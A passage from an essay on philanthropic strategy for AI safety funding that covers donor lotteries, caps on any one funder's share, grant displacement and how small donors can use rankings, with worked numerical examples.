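Splitting the cost doesn't remove the incentive to let others pay, because a funder can lower its share by ranking a popular project lower. Oliver Habryka, who runs the platform, describes a similar problem with evaluators in Chen's *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. An evaluator may rank a good organisation too low because they expect others to recommend it. Habryka thinks funders should decide last so that they can check for this. A funding order based on marginal value also has the S-process's difficulty with thresholds, but the final approval gives donors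 a chance to notice a half-funded laboratory.

### Donor lotteries

Donors who can't agree on a project, or who each have too little money to make careful research worthwhile, can use a *donor lottery*. They pool their money and draw one donor at random to decide where all of it goes. Each donor's chance of winning is proportional to the amount they contributed.

For example, if 20 donors each put $50,000 into a lottery, each has a 5% chance of directing $1 million. On average, each still directs $50,000. Suppose a donor could remove 0.01 risk points with $50,000, or 0.4 points by funding a whole project with $1 million. A 5% chance of removing 0.4 points is worth 0.02 points, so the lottery doubles the expected benefit of that donor's money.

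The winner also has more reason to investigate. If twenty donors each spend 20 hours on research, they use 400 hours in total. A single winner could spend 100 hours, researching much more deeply than each donor would have while saving 300 hours overall. If returns diminish between $50,000 and $1 million, saving research time may be the only benefit.

Weinstein and Zeckhauser rejected lotteries for public projects, but private donors can choose to enter one. The donors don't have to agree about what is worth funding, because each wants only a 5% chance to use the whole pot. Donors to a shared fund, by contrast, must accept its managers' choices. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a large contribution to a shared fund, a commitment of $7.5 million to The Alignment Project for independent research.

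### Limits on one funder's share

Even a funder that can afford a whole project may not want to pay for all of it, and the recipient may not want that either. Many leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). In policy work, a group's funding sources can affect how others see it. For instance, a right-of-centre group benefits from having right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from having European ones.

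When one funder limits its share of a project's funding, other donors' money becomes more valuable until the project is fully funded. Suppose an evaluation organisation needs $20 million, and its main funder will cover any shortfall but pay no more than half of the total.

| Other donors give | Main funder gives | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million | $6 million | $12 million |
| $8 million | $8 million | $16 million |
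| $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| $12 million | $8 million | $20 million |

Each dollar that other donors give, up to $10 million in total, brings in another dollar from the main funder. If the organisation needs at least $16 million to open, raising other donors' contributions from $6 million to $8 million makes the whole project possible. Beyond $10 million, each extra dollar from other donors only saves the main funder a dollar.

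Coefficient Giving describes the first effect as an implicit match. In October 2025, partly because of this effect, it believed it could typically recommend grants to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. But Coefficient Giving has an interest in attracting such donors, and the estimate predates this year's large increase in spending. Limits on a funder's share don't always apply. Coefficient Giving is currently Resolution's only funder, although Resolution hopes to find others once it has shown some success.

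FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and its main supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Having several donors should make an organisation less vulnerable if one leaves, but donors can also run short of money at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several of the field's largest donors have much of their wealth tied to AI companies. If those companies lost most of their value, four such donors would protect an organisation much less than four whose wealth came from different industries.

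### When one grant displaces another

The last row of the table is a case of *displacement*, in which one donor's gift leads another to give less. The gift still has some value if the other donor spends the saved money well. If *d* is the probability of full displacement, *v* is the project's value per million dollars and *w* is the value of the other donor's next grant, the expected value per million is

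(1 − *d*) × *v* + *d* × *w*.

Suppose a project is worth 0.5 points per million, but there is an 80% chance that a foundation would have paid for it anyway. If so, giving to the project frees the foundation's money for its next grant, which is worth 0.2 points per million. The gift is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26 points per million. A project worth 0.3 that nobody else would fund is a better choice, even though it ranks lower.

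The result also depends on what limits the foundation's grantmaking. If it has too few staff to find another good grant this year, the money it saves may go unspent. If we ignore any later use of that money, *w* is then zero and the gift is worth only 0.1 points per million. Coefficient Giving says it is short of staff time, so a donor who replaces one of its planned grants may achieve little in the near term. Finding and investigating a project that its staff haven't had time to consider may achieve much more.

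Donors can reduce displacement by telling each other their plans, but they have an incentive not to. If one foundation announces that it will fill any gap, others will spend their money elsewhere. But if two foundations each privately expect the other to fill the gap, the project may get nothing. A firm promise to pay a fixed share, such as half of the first $20 million, avoids both problems, because other donors can contribute up to $10 million without reducing the promised amount.

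### When a small donor can use a ranking

A donor with $10,000 usually needs only to find the project where another $10,000 does the most good. Almost every organisation on the list can use the whole gift, so the donor doesn't have to solve a knapsack problem. The donor can also treat everyone else's grants as fixed. If an enforcement office already has its funding, the office's effect on an evaluation team is part of the team's marginal value.

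A ranking is then a reasonable guide if it is recent, estimates marginal value given what other donors have funded, and accounts for displacement. It works best for organisations that can expand their work gradually as funding increases. It also works for a group that has an uncertain funding threshold and many other donors whose giving is hard to predict, because a small gift then has a small chance of making a large difference.

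A $10,000 donation alone achieves nothing for a new laboratory with a known minimum cost and no other backers. A conditional pledge, a donor lottery or a fund would be better. Some funds make grants small enough for individual donors to add a noticeable amount. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants from its fund, ranging from $63,000 to $500,000. Apart Research got $200,000 for a team testing AI models for manipulation, half from the fund and half from donors in the Founders Pledge community.

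Small donors who follow the same list can together have the effect of one large donor. If 1,000 people each give $10,000 to the top-ranked organisation, it gets $10 million, which may be far more than it can use well. Whoever publishes the list should say how much each organisation can receive before the value of additional money falls below the published estimate, and update that amount as donations arrive.
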